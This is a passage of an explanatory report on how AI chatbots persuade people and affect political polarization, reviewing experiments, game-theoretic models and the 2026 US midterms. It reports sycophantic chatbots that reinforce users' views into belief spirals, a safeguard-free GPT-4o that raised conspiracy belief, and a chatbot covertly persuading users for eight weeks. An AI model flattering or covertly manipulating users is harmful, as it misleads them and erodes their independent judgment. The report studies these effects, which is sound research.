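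An agreeable chatbot may improve how people treat each other. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people who first talked with a chatbot that reinforced their views expressed more agreement with others in a later online discussion. But those who first talked with an opposing chatbot were the most likely to change their position during the discussion, so being pleasant to opponents does not seem to be the same as being open to their arguments.

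All these experiments used short conversations, but people usually worry about chatbots agreeing with users for months. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a mathematical model in which a sycophantic AI can lead even a perfectly rational user into a spiral, where the user suggests an idea, the chatbot affirms it, and the user comes back with a bolder version.

A simpler calculation shows how a chatbot's repeated agreement could build confidence. Suppose a man thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a planned data center will poison his town's water, and believes that his chatbot is twice as likely to agree with a true claim as with a false one. Each time it agrees, he should double his odds. After three separate agreements the odds are 8 to 1, so he is 89 percent sure, and after five he is 97 percent sure. But if the chatbot would have agreed whether or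 not the claim was true, he should still be at 50 percent.

He could escape by asking the opposite question, or by noticing that his chatbot never disagrees. Frequent users may learn to do this. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning than other people did. But people choose how often to use AI, so frequent use may not be what made them open to correction. A better test would randomly assign people to agreeing or ordinary chatbots for several months, then measure their political views.

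## When persuasion divides people and when it brings them together

In the earlier example, one resident rates the data center moratorium at 30 and another rates it at 70. If equal numbers of people in a town hold each view, and a chatbot still moves people 10 points toward whatever it argues for, whether the town becomes more divided depends on which arguments each group hears.

| What people hear | Opponents | Supporters | Gap | Town average |
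|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 70 | 40 | 50 |
| Each group hears the other side | 40 | 60 | 20 | 50 |
| Each group hears its own side | 20 | 80 | 60 | 50 |
| Everyone hears the case for the moratorium | 40 | 80 | 40 | 60 |

Arguments usually move opponents more than people who already agree. Suppose an opposing argument moves people 15 points and a welcome one moves them 5. If a share q of each group hears the other side and the rest hear their own, each group moves an average of 15q points toward the middle and 5(1 − q) points away from it. These cancel out when q is 0.25, so the gap grows only if less than a quarter of each group hears the other side.

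People who choose their own chatbots might well fall below a quarter. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans discussed an issue of their choice with a chatbot. It presented itself as a supporter of their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them. Participants were most satisfied with the chatbot that supported their party and agreed with them, and most willing to have more discussions like that.

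Because persuasive effects fade, the conversations people enjoy also have an advantage. If 40 percent of each shift remains after a month, a gap that fell from 40 points to 20 will have grown back to 32. Someone who talks with an agreeable chatbot every day can keep renewing its effect, whereas a conversation that researchers arrange usually happens once.

### Chatbots that argue for the middle

A chatbot can also try to bring both groups toward a compromise. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) tested this in two randomized trials. In December 2024, 811 Americans rated how much their country should support Ukraine, from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (do whatever it takes to help Ukraine win). Walter excluded people who chose 4, which meant keeping support at its current level. About half of the participants then talked for up to six minutes with a version of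 GPT-4o that tried to move them to 4. It had a list of fact-checked arguments for each side.

In this group, 33 percent moved closer to the middle, compared with 9 percent of the control group, though most people in both groups didn't move. The gap between liberals and conservatives shrank by 15 percent, from 1.86 steps on the scale to 1.58. About a month later, Walter surveyed the participants again under a different researcher's name so that they wouldn't connect the two surveys. Seventy percent replied, and the effect was still significant.

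Walter calls the control group's chatbot neutral, but it had instructions to validate people's opinions and make them more confident, so these people were hearing their own side. According to the table, that should have pushed liberals and conservatives apart, but the gap between them barely changed, from 1.80 to 1.84, and only 7 percent of people moved further from the middle. The war was almost three years old by then, and a chatbot may have had little to add to what people already believed. A seven-step scale could also miss small shifts like those that Rathje and colleagues found when a chatbot agreed with people about gun control.

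In August 2025, Walter compared three ways of persuading people about whether the United States should admit fewer immigrants. Some people talked with a chatbot, some read a list of arguments, and some chatted online with a participant from the other side, who would earn $1 for persuading them. The chatbot and the human persuaders had the same list of arguments. Opinions moved toward the middle by an average of 0.24 steps among people who read the list, 0.14 among those who talked with the chatbot, and 0.10 among those who talked with a person. The last change was not statistically significant, and neither were the differences between the three groups. People enjoyed the chatbot most and felt that it addressed their concerns best, but it had no advantage in changing their minds.

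That seems to conflict with the contest in which AI beat champion debaters. Walter's human persuaders were ordinary participants, so they should have been easier to beat. But AI seemed to beat the debaters by making far more factual claims, and Walter had given everyone the same material. The chatbot still used more of it, a median of five arguments per conversation to the human persuaders' three. However, the more arguments it used, the less the people it talked to moved toward the middle. This is only a correlation, and the chatbot may have used more arguments because those people resisted.

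The immigration trial also had no group that only answered the question twice, and some people would probably have drifted toward the middle anyway. The human persuaders moved 0.12 steps toward the middle, almost as far as the people who talked with the chatbot. They may have learned something from their partners, or their shift may have had nothing to do with persuasion.

Neither trial did much to reduce people's dislike of their opponents. In the Ukraine trial, people who talked with the moderating chatbot said they understood their opponents better, but they didn't like them any more than the control group did. In the immigration trial, the chatbot made people slightly more likely to say that opponents shared their moral values, by 2.9 points out of 100. When Walter gave people $1 and let them share it with someone from the other side, all three groups gave away between 20 and 25 cents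 on average.

A larger difference in feelings appeared before anyone had talked. People who knew they were about to chat with another person rated their opponents 57 out of 100, while the other two groups rated them 48. Walter suggests that expecting to meet an opponent made people feel warmer. Another possibility is that some people who strongly disliked their opponents dropped out when they learned they would have to talk to one. The conversations didn't add to the goodwill, and afterward people said they understood the other side less well than before.

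### Warmer feelings that don't last

In Kim and colleagues' study, chatbots changed people's feelings but not their opinions, nearly the opposite of Walter's result. The researchers measured affective polarization by asking people how warmly they felt toward each party, from 0 to 100, and subtracting the rating for the other party from the rating for their own. The average difference was 47.5 points before the conversations. A chatbot from the other party that agreed with people reduced the difference by 5.3 points compared with one from their own party that also agreed. The researchers cite an estimate that a 2-point reduction would undo about three years of rising hostility between American partisans.

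Compared with a chatbot that shared people's party and agreed with them, one that shared their party but *disagreed* reduced the difference between their warmth toward their own party and toward the other party by 3.1 points. This counts as less polarization, but it happened mainly because people felt colder toward their own party, and they felt hardly any warmer toward their opponents. The experiment had no group that skipped the conversation, so some of the apparent improvement could have come from the agreeing chatbot making people more hostile.

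Agreement from an opponent had a similar effect whether people had chosen to discuss the economy or a subject such as guns or abortion. Disagreement from their own side reduced polarization only on subjects other than the economy. These results don't suggest that disputes over values are harder to calm, although people who chose to discuss abortion may differ from those who chose the economy. When the researchers surveyed people again at least four weeks later, the differences in feelings had disappeared.

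In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) had most of their 527 American participants debate or discuss a political question with GPT-5.1, while 58 wrote an essay alone. Those who defended their own view against the AI softened it more than those who defended theirs in an essay. Their feelings toward people on the other side also improved, though the advantage over essay writers fell just short of statistical significance. Two weeks later, the improvement in feelings had disappeared.

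Other participants had to argue against their own view, an exercise that has made students more moderate in classroom debates. It worked less well here, probably because the AI argued fluently for the participants' real view and gave them reasons to keep it.

### AI that drafts a common statement

A mediator doesn't need to argue for any position. In 2024, researchers mostly at Google DeepMind published results from the Habermas Machine, a system that writes statements a divided group can endorse. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who emphasized communication as a way to reach mutual understanding. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain how it works:

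1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, based on what that person wrote.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election and shows the group the winners.
5. Members vote on these and criticize the winning statement, and the system repeats the process to produce a revised version.

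A round on one question took about 15 minutes. Participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators, and they were less divided on the issue afterward. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56 percent preferred the AI's statements, a fairly modest lead. The machine weighted minority opinions in proportion to their numbers in its first statements and gave them extra weight after the criticism. The researchers repeated the experiment with a representative British sample, and on some topics different groups shifted in the same direction.

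This is some of the best evidence that AI can reduce division, because the participants disagreed with one another and each had a say in the result. But they gave up nothing by approving a paragraph about the voting age. In a real dispute, a group might endorse a statement that data centers should "benefit local people" and still disagree about whether to build one. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarizes a philosophical objection from Volpe, who argues that designing a system to maximize consensus may conflict with letting people reason for themselves, and that Habermas never made consensus the goal of deliberation.

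The other obstacle is the effort that deliberation takes. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that an AI mediator can handle thousands of opinions, but people must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes delegating the deliberation to AI representatives. That would save time, but if reading other people's opinions helps bring a group together, people who send a representative may stay as divided as before.

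### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Some conspiracy theories make a conflict worse by blaming a crime on the other side. Within a week of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, 38 percent of Americans had heard the claim that Democratic operatives planned it, and 12 percent believed it. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could counter such beliefs while the news was fresh. They ran one experiment with 472 people in the days after that attack and another with 1,042 people after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. All the participants suspected a conspiracy and described it in their own words.

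An AI that argued against the theory reduced belief in it by about 7 points out of 100 in both experiments, compared with an AI that discussed something unrelated. It also reduced belief by 6 points more than a list of the known facts did. Almost nothing was known about Trump's attacker at the time, so the AI relied less on evidence than it does with old conspiracy theories. It more often asked questions, recommended credible sources and advised people not to draw conclusions yet. The researchers found no reliable difference in the effect between Democrats and Republicans.

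Two months after the first attack, police charged another man with attempting to assassinate Trump. The odds of believing that only a select few would ever know the truth about the new incident were about half as high among people who had talked with the debunking AI. But in the follow-up to the Kirk experiment, people who had talked with the debunking AI were just as suspicious as everyone else about a deadly attack on a church in Michigan, though they scored 3.3 points lower on belief in conspiracies generally. The failure to find an effect on beliefs about the church attack deserves more weight because the Kirk follow-up was preregistered and the original Trump experiment was not.

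In the Kirk experiment, researchers also asked about support for political violence. It averaged 12.1 among people who had talked with the debunking AI and 12.0 among those who had discussed something unrelated. Both averages were near the bottom of the scale, so even a very effective conversation could not have lowered them much.

In separate experiments, Costello and colleagues found that the same method can spread conspiracy theories. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against a theory and raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for one.

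The effects on what people would say in public were much less even. In a later experiment with four newer models, participants wrote a social media post about the theory and said how likely they would be to share it. When the models argued against the theory, the share of participants who would post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points. When the models argued for it, that share rose by at most 9 points, and that increase could have been due to chance. The posts were only a writing exercise, but the result suggests that people may hesitate to repeat a claim that an AI has persuaded them to believe. If so, conspiracy theories would spread less from person to person than the changes in private belief suggest.

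### Whether hostility leads to violence

AI that makes people dislike their opponents would be most dangerous if that dislike led them to support violence or undemocratic acts. Broockman, Kalla and Westwood (2023), in *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?*, tested whether it does with a trust game. One player receives some money and can send part of it to another player. The amount sent triples, and the second player decides how much to return. Every participant was the second player and believed the first supported the other party. In some games the first player sent a large part of the money in all three rounds, and in others sent nothing.

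People who had generous partners felt much better about the other party and less uncomfortable with the idea of dealing with its members. But they became no more supportive of democratic norms, which the researchers measured partly by asking about partisan violence. They also held their own party's legislators to the same standards as before and were no more supportive of bipartisanship. The researchers used the game in four experiments. In a fifth, they corrected people's false beliefs about the other party and asked them to think about a friend who supported it, which also had no effect on support for democratic norms. Voelkel and colleagues also reported in 2023 that reducing dislike did not reliably reduce antidemocratic attitudes.

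In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, people who defended their own view against the AI felt better about the other side, but their support for democratic norms fell relative to that of essay writers. This may be an artifact of the measure, because 44 percent of answers were already at the top of the scale before the conversation, leaving support more room to fall than to rise. The comparison group was also very small.

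The best experimental evidence for a connection comes from outside the United States. University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous?* describes an experiment in nine democracies in which some people listed three things that supporters of their favorite and least favorite parties have in common. In six countries, this made them 3 to 10 points warmer toward supporters of their least favorite party, though the American result was statistically uncertain. Across all nine, people who did the exercise became less willing to discriminate against opponents and more supportive of their right to take part in elections. Lars Erik Berntzen, one of the researchers, concludes that too much polarization is dangerous. He suggests that hostility in the United States may have become too high for a short exercise to reduce, and warns against treating Americans as typical.

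The results are weaker for the outcomes closest to escalation. Berntzen says people became more willing to compromise, but the increase across the nine countries was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested. Support for aggression against opponents didn't change. Like support for violence in the Kirk experiment, it was very low to begin with.

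These findings don't rule out that *increasing* dislike would do harm. Broockman and colleagues mainly succeeded in reducing it. The researchers in the nine-country experiment also asked some people to list differences between the two groups of supporters, but that didn't make them more hostile, so the researchers couldn't study the consequences of greater hostility. If support for violence is already near zero, it can't fall much when people like each other more, but it could still rise when they like each other less.

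These experiments also change how individuals feel without changing the country around them. Widespread hostility might affect even people whose feelings never change, for example because politicians behave differently when their voters hate the other side. VoxDev's *Political Polarisation* (2025) links polarization to lower trust and weaker electoral accountability, often with worse effects in poorer countries, where institutions are weaker. Even if AI-driven hostility did little damage in the United States, it might do more in poorer countries.

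Disputes over money can create hostility too. In *Beyond Observational Relationships*, Gidron, Adams and colleagues (2025) asked people in ten Western countries questions that brought to mind either economic or cultural debates. Both kinds of question increased dislike between supporters of different parties, and the effect of the cultural questions came mainly from immigration. A chatbot that keeps bringing up taxes could therefore make people more hostile to the other party.

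### What a change in opinion says about conflict

Greatly narrowing the gap between two groups doesn't necessarily bring them closer to a deal, because a deal also depends on how much each will compromise. In the town with average ratings of 30 and 70, suppose each rating stands for a policy, from no restrictions at 0 to a total ban at 100, and each group accepts any policy within 15 points of its average rating. Opponents accept anything from 15 to 45 and supporters anything from 55 to 85, so no policy is acceptable to both.

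If hearing the other side moves the groups to 40 and 60, both will accept anything from 45 to 55. But if the same conversations also convince people that the moratorium is a matter of principle, they may accept only policies within 5 points of their own position. Opponents would then accept 35 to 45 and supporters 55 to 65. A survey would show that the gap had halved, but no policy would be acceptable to both groups. The groups can also reach agreement without changing their views on the moratorium. If they stay at 30 and 70 but become willing to accept anything within 25 points, both will accept any policy from 45 to 55.

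People can become more moderate in their opinions without becoming more willing to compromise. In Walter's immigration trial, the human persuaders became more moderate, but their willingness to compromise stayed about the same, and their feelings toward opponents became slightly more negative. Researchers studying AI persuasion would learn more about conflict if they asked people which deals they would accept, and then had the two sides negotiate one.

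Averages are even less useful for measuring the risk of violence, since very few people commit it. Suppose a chatbot talks with 10,000 residents of a town, whose support for political violence averages 12 out of 100. It lowers nearly everyone's score by 1 point but raises ten people's scores from 50 to 95. The average falls to about 11, and a survey of 1,000 residents would probably include no more than one of the ten. Researchers would report that the chatbot had made the town slightly more peaceful. To find out whether it had, they would need to count threats and attacks and compare the town with similar places where people hadn't used the chatbot.

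## What persuaders gain from a divided public

A skilled persuader may benefit from a divided public. In *Polarization by Design*, Kunievsky (2025) models a government that can pay to shift public opinion, and asks what it will do as AI lowers the cost. In the model, a government with no rival never makes the public more united and sometimes pays to divide it.

### A government that might change its mind

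Kunievsky calls whoever governs the "elite". Suppose an elite decides each year whether to permit new data centers. It wants to permit them when electricity is plentiful and ban them when electricity is short. The electricity supply is the "state of the world", and it changes at random from year to year. The elite gains H in any year when it gets the law it wants, and nothing otherwise.

The elite also needs a majority. Let p be the share of people who support permits. The law allows data centers if p is above ½ and bans them if p is below ½. If p is exactly ½, the elite can choose either outcome. Each year, the elite learns the state and can then shift opinion before the law takes effect. The cost is convex, so shifting opinion by 20 points costs more than twice as much as shifting it by 10.

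Kunievsky proves that this elite never moves opinion away from an even split. Support of 51 percent passes the same law as support of 90 percent, so the extra support gains the elite nothing today. It becomes a burden if electricity runs short, because the elite then has to change the minds of 40 percent of the public instead of 1 percent. For the same reason, an elite that faces a hostile majority moves opinion only as far as an even split. Over many years, opinion either stays where it is or drifts toward an even split and remains there once it arrives.

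In a two-year example, H = 1 and both states are equally likely. The elite values next year's results at 0.9 of this year's (its discount factor), and a shift costs k times the square of its size. Electricity is plentiful this year and p is 0.8, so the elite already has the majority it needs.

If persuasion is expensive, with k = 25, reversing that majority next year would cost 25 × 0.3² = 2.25, more than the elite would gain, so it would accept the wrong law. Leaving opinion alone gives it 1 this year and an even chance of 1 next year, worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45 in total. To keep the cost of a reversal from exceeding the gain, the elite would have to lower support to 0.7 or less this year, which would give it at most 1.20 in total. It therefore leaves opinion at 0.8.

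If k = 4, a reversal costs only 0.36, so the elite will make one whenever electricity runs short. Doing nothing this year is worth 1 + 0.9 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.36) = 1.738. If the elite instead moves support to q this year, the total is

1 − 4(0.8 − q)² + 0.9 × [1 − 0.5 × 4(q − 0.5)²].

This value peaks at 1.788 when q is about 0.71. The elite therefore persuades about 9 percent of the public to stop supporting a law that the elite currently wants, because this makes a later reversal easier.

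The advantage is only 0.05, a twentieth of what the right law is worth for one year. The elite starts to intervene when the cost of persuasion, k, falls below about 16, and its target is 0.71 at every lower value of k. Even cheaper persuasion would not make it move opinion further, because the costs of shifting opinion now and reversing it later fall in the same proportion. At k = 1, the elite would gain only about 0.01 by preparing.

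Kunievsky concludes more generally that cheaper persuasion speeds up the move toward an even split. His proof treats the value of the future as fixed, but permanently cheaper persuasion would change that value by reducing the need to prepare for a reversal. His numerical solutions don't have this problem, and they still show elites intervening over a wider range of opinion as persuasion gets cheaper.

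Better forecasts can weaken the incentive to divide the public. If electricity had a 90 percent chance of staying plentiful, the elite in the example would lower support only to about 0.78. AI could make the public easier to divide but, by improving forecasts, also give a government less reason to divide it.

### Two rivals

Kunievsky then adds a second elite, which takes power next and always wants the opposite law. A narrow majority is now risky for the first elite, because the rival can overturn it with little persuasion. The first elite may prefer a public so united that reversing the majority would take the rival at least as much effort as the change is worth to it.

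In the example, the rival will spend up to 1 to change the law. At k = 25, that isn't enough to overturn an 80 percent majority, so the first elite doesn't try to change opinion. At k = 8 it would be enough, so the first elite raises support to 85 percent, which the rival can't afford to overturn. At k = 4, only unanimous support is safe. Raising support to 100 percent costs the first elite 0.16 and gives it a total of 1.29, compared with 1.00 for staying at 80 percent. If persuasion is any cheaper, no majority is safe and the first elite stops trying to protect one.

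| Cost of persuasion (k) | Support for permits with one elite | Support for permits with a rival |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

Cheaper persuasion can therefore unite the public when elites compete, but not if it becomes very cheap. Kunievsky also simulated rivals who alternate in power for a long time. When persuasion was expensive, they often did not try to shift opinion if the public was united. When it was very cheap, opinion converged on an even split, because neither side could keep a majority and both wanted to be able to win it back.

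### What the model leaves out

"Polarization" in this model means only how evenly the public is split. Two equal camps that disagree mildly about a bicycle lane are fully polarized, while a town where 90 percent of people hate the other 10 percent is not very polarized. Kunievsky acknowledges that other researchers measure the distance between groups or their dislike of each other. By his measure, a campaign that raises support for a moratorium from 30 to 50 percent has polarized the public, even if it persuaded people with good arguments.

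The model also has no sacred values, because the elite can change anyone's mind if it spends enough. If 55 percent of people would never stop supporting permits, the elite could not reach an even split however much it spent, so it would gain nothing by moving toward one. Opinions in the model also stay where the elite puts them, whereas in experiments most of the effect of a conversation with AI disappears within months. An elite that had to keep renewing a division would have less reason to create one. Kunievsky also leaves out the damage that division does, such as political violence. In the example with k = 4, the elite would leave opinion alone if it expected to bear even a small part of that damage.

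The elite in the model wants a divided public so that it can switch positions later, because it doesn't know which law it will want next year. A movement that wants superintelligence banned whatever happens doesn't need that flexibility. The model predicts that such a movement would do nothing if it already had a majority and no rival. The model therefore fits a pragmatic government better than it fits the people most committed to an ideological conflict.

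Persuaders who only want to win can have a different reason to divide people. *Strategic Extremism* (Glaeser, Ponzetto and Shapiro, 2005) argues that American parties can gain from extreme positions, even though the voters they need to win over are in the middle, by getting their own supporters to vote or donate. An extreme message helps if supporters are more likely to hear it than opponents, who might turn out to vote against the party if they heard it. During the 2004 Republican convention, for example, the Bush campaign held a closed rally for Christian conservatives at which a senator called for a more conservative agenda than the one presented on television.

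Glaeser and colleagues compared what the parties said with what happened when they governed. The parties' platforms moved far apart on abortion, but abortion rates did not depend on which party was in power. The platforms sounded moderate and similar on taxes, but tax rates differed considerably. The researchers infer that the parties' extremism on abortion was mostly strategy. This evidence is suggestive at best, since court rulings limited what either party could do about abortion.

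In their model, the issue that divides parties depends partly on who hears their messages. Parties that reach supporters through churches become more extreme on religion, and parties whose audiences are defined by economic interests become more extreme on economics. A chatbot can speak privately to either kind of audience. If the model is right, AI could make campaigns more extreme about electricity bills as well as the future of humanity.

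### Persuading people by finding them a good deal

Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that the easiest way to persuade people to do something is to find an action that is in their interests and show them why. When Lyndon Johnson led the Democrats in the US Senate, he treated all 203 committee seats as tradable. He persuaded senators to exchange their seats for ones they valued more, and he gained influence in return. Binder expects AI to do this for far more people, because it can keep track of what they all want and search for trades that no human would find.

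Suppose a company wants to build a data center, nearby residents fear higher bills, and a school can't afford its heating. An AI working for the company might propose that the company pay for the new power lines and give the school its waste heat. The AI could then persuade everyone by telling the truth. Unlike Kunievsky's elite, which benefits from a public split into equal camps, this AI would benefit from people wanting different things. Since both sides usually lose something by fighting, as in the bargaining model, there should often be deals for such an AI to find.

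Binder offers an argument and a historical example, not an experiment. People often ignore true advice about their health, so a good case isn't always enough to persuade them. He also accepts that manipulation is part of persuasion, and that honest deals can be dangerous. Each person might gain from dealing with a powerful AI but still wish it had less power. Someone who refuses a deal loses all of its benefit and does almost nothing to stop the AI from gaining power through deals with everyone else.

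If Binder is right, AI should find such deals more easily in material conflicts than in ideological ones, though he doesn't make this claim himself. AI persuasion could then calm disputes over money while doing much less for disputes over values, even if it were equally good at changing opinions in both.

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier describes a similar limit. He imagines personal AI agents that negotiate constantly for their users. For instance, a delivery truck's agent might pay the family of a child with asthma for permission to drive down their street, or choose another route. But he concedes that such a system cannot "price the non-negotiable", such as a discovery that would let one person threaten civilization, and he leaves those dangers to the state. People who want to prohibit superintelligence consider it one of those dangers, so they would not sell their consent to it.

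Experiments with human negotiators also support the inference. Suppose a town and a developer have to settle water use and working hours. For the town, getting its way is worth 8 points on water and 2 on hours, and for the developer the values are reversed. Each side gets 5 points if they split both issues evenly, but 8 if each gives way on the issue it cares less about.

People who see a dispute as a matter of values tend to miss trades like this. *Whatever we negotiate is not what I like* (Schuster, Majer and Trötschel, 2020) reports two preregistered experiments, with 176 and 310 participants, in which the two sides' values were different but not opposed. Negotiators thinking about values were more averse to trade-offs and proposed more halfway compromises than those thinking about practical benefits. In the larger experiment, the negotiators thinking about values also got worse results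 for themselves and for the two sides combined.

Knowing how to negotiate well may not be enough to overcome this. *Activating an Integrative Mindset Improves the Subjective Outcomes of Value-Driven Conflicts* (Schuster, Harinck and Trötschel, 2022) describes research that encouraged some of its 253 participants to be collaborative, curious and creative. With this encouragement, people motivated by practical benefits made more trade-offs, but those motivated by values did not, though they felt better about the outcome.

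*Do Negotiation Interventions Matter?* (Harinck and Druckman, 2017) studied 127 pairs of negotiators. Pairs in a conflict over values generally reached worse joint results than pairs in a conflict over resources, but the pattern reversed when negotiators first thought positively about each other. An AI mediator could easily prompt people to do that. It could also look for symbolic concessions, which made Israelis and Palestinians with sacred values less hostile, while offers of money made them angrier.

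### Who gets the best persuaders

Rich campaigns and companies may be able to afford better AI than their opponents. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, distinguish gaps in access to AI agents, in their quality, and in their number. They worry that wealthy groups could use swarms of agents to flood public consultations or spread personalized propaganda. They also point out that cheap agents could help ordinary citizens draft policy proposals and run campaigns.

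A poor campaign may find it fairly easy to match the quality of a rich campaign's AI in political conversations, since Hackenburg and colleagues made a small open model as persuasive as a far larger commercial one. Paying for as many conversations, or for as much of the advertising that gets people to start them, is harder.

Model quality may matter more when agents bargain directly with each other. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models bought and sold belongings for 69 employees. In two test runs, each employee was randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The median price was $12, and for the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

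The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant a deal was fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Not noticing may prevent quarrels for a while, but people who later discover they have been losing money could stop trusting deals that AI proposes. The disadvantage was smaller in *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), where buyers with weaker agents paid about 2 percent more than buyers whose agents matched the seller's.

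Krier proposes that governments or charities pay for a basic agent for people who can't afford one, much as public defenders represent people who can't afford a lawyer. That would close the gap in access, but the basic agent could still lose to a better one.

Unequal access would also change the contest between the rival elites in Kunievsky's model, which assumes they face equal costs. Suppose persuasion costs more for the elite in power (k = 25) than for its rival (k = 4). The rival can overturn an 80 percent majority for 0.36, but the elite in power would have to spend 1.00 to make that majority unanimous, which is more than the protection is worth. If the costs are reversed, an elite in power with only 55 percent support can raise it to 70 percent for 0.09, and the rival can no longer afford to overturn the majority.

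## What AI persuasion has done in real campaigns, including the fight over AI

In Kunievsky's model, a persuader who pays enough can always move opinion. Real campaigns also need people's attention, which researchers get in experiments by paying participants to talk with the AI. A long field experiment and the 2026 US midterm elections give some idea of what happens when people can ignore a persuasive AI or talk with it about something else.

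### Eight weeks with a secretly biased chatbot

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. They preregistered the experiment and assigned participants at random to one of three groups:

- Covert persuasion: a custom-built chatbot argued against the person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without revealing that it was trying to persuade.
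- No persuasion: an unmodified chatbot.
- Open persuasion: an unmodified chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the covert persuasion produced a shift of 1 percentage point and the open conversation a shift of 21.

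Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Someone who wants a recipe or help with a spreadsheet gives it no opening to discuss economic policy. If only 5 percent of users raised the policy, and the chatbot moved each of them as far as the open conversation moved people, the average shift across all users would be only about 1 point.

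But the average would also be 1 point if everyone raised the policy and the chatbot's remarks had almost no effect on them. If the average was small because the policy rarely came up, a covert chatbot could have a much larger effect on a subject that people bring up every day, but it probably couldn't if the remarks themselves were weak.

Timing may also have favored the open conversation. It came at the end, whereas an argument made in the second week had six weeks to wear off, and in earlier experiments most of an AI's effect disappeared within a month. The estimate of the covert effect, 0.034, is also imprecise. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and 0.034 is close to the smallest effect an experiment that size can detect. The true effect might be zero or twice the estimate, but either would be far below 0.36.

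An experiment on one economic policy can't show whether covert persuasion works better on questions of value. It is also weak evidence about division, because the chatbot argued against whatever each person already believed, which would have brought the two camps closer together if it had worked. A chatbot that secretly strengthened its users' views would better test whether everyday use divides people. The Princeton team measured a slight drift in ChatGPT toward users' own party, which suggests that this is worth testing.

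Even a 1-point effect could decide a very close vote if the owner of a popular chatbot applied it to every user.

### Advertisements and text messages in the midterms

Campaigns used AI in the 2026 midterms mainly to make advertisements. The Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) lists at least 164 ads that campaigns and their allies had generated or enhanced with AI by September 4. Spending on such ads reached $137 million by late October (Rogelberg, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, 2026). Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) gives the total after the election. That total is more than 3,000 times the amount spent in the 2024 cycle, which implies that less than about $62,000 was spent then. Republican-affiliated groups produced 90 percent of the ads.

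These totals show how common the tool has become, but they don't measure how well it persuades. The money went to promoting the ads, so a campaign that used AI for one image and then bought a month of television time would add the cost of the whole month. Ads are also fixed messages, and in experiments AI has been less persuasive in fixed messages than in conversation. Rogelberg reports that over 70 percent of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure, so many viewers may not have known that AI was involved.

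The AI-generated ads don't seem to have won the election for the people who paid for them. James Talarico was among the candidates imitated most often in opponents' deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos or recordings, but he won the Senate race in Texas. Javaid (2026) also reports in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning how to use AI. Talarico's victory is weak evidence that the deepfakes had no effect, because he might have won by more without them.

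Chatbots that text voters are closer to the AI in the experiments. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), a person nearly always writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over when the voter replies. Vector Political, a firm that sells such chatbots, told NPR that it had sent 2.5 million texts by July and had between 20,000 and 30,000 conversations. Tadepalli cites less encouraging results from a single campaign. The last column of the table below shows how many long exchanges each set of figures implies.

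| | Voters who replied | Repliers who stayed | Long exchanges per 10,000 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector Political | 5–10% | 10–20% (ten or more texts) | 50–200 |
| Campaign cited by Tadepalli | 1.7% | 10–20% (an hour or more) | 17–34 |

If each long exchange had the same effect as the open conversation in the eight-week experiment, 21 in every 100 people who had one would change their answer. At that rate, the campaign that Tadepalli cites would change between 4 and 7 minds for every 10,000 voters it contacted, and Vector Political's clients would change between 10 and 42. These estimates are probably too high, because people who answer a candidate's texts are more likely to support that candidate already.

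Besides trying to persuade voters, the chatbots collect information about what each voter wants, and campaigns use it to plan later messages. This could help with targeting even if a chatbot changed nobody's mind.

### What polling errors can show

Tadepalli argues that if AI messaging was effective, it should have produced a late swing toward the side that used it, which polls would have partly missed. Republicans paid for most of the AI ads, so they should have beaten their polls. Instead, polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points.

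This is weak evidence because polls go wrong for many reasons. Suppose Democrats were less willing to answer surveys, so that polls would have underestimated them by five points even without AI. If AI ads then won one point for Republicans, the error would be four points, as Tadepalli reports. If the survey bias were smaller, the same error could appear even if the ads had no effect, or if they annoyed people and cost Republicans votes.

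A late swing isn't quite what one would expect from the ads either, because campaigns had already spent $137 million of the $187 million by October 21. Polls in the final two weeks should therefore have captured much of the ads' effect. The argument also concerns ads, whereas AI's advantage over people comes from long conversations.

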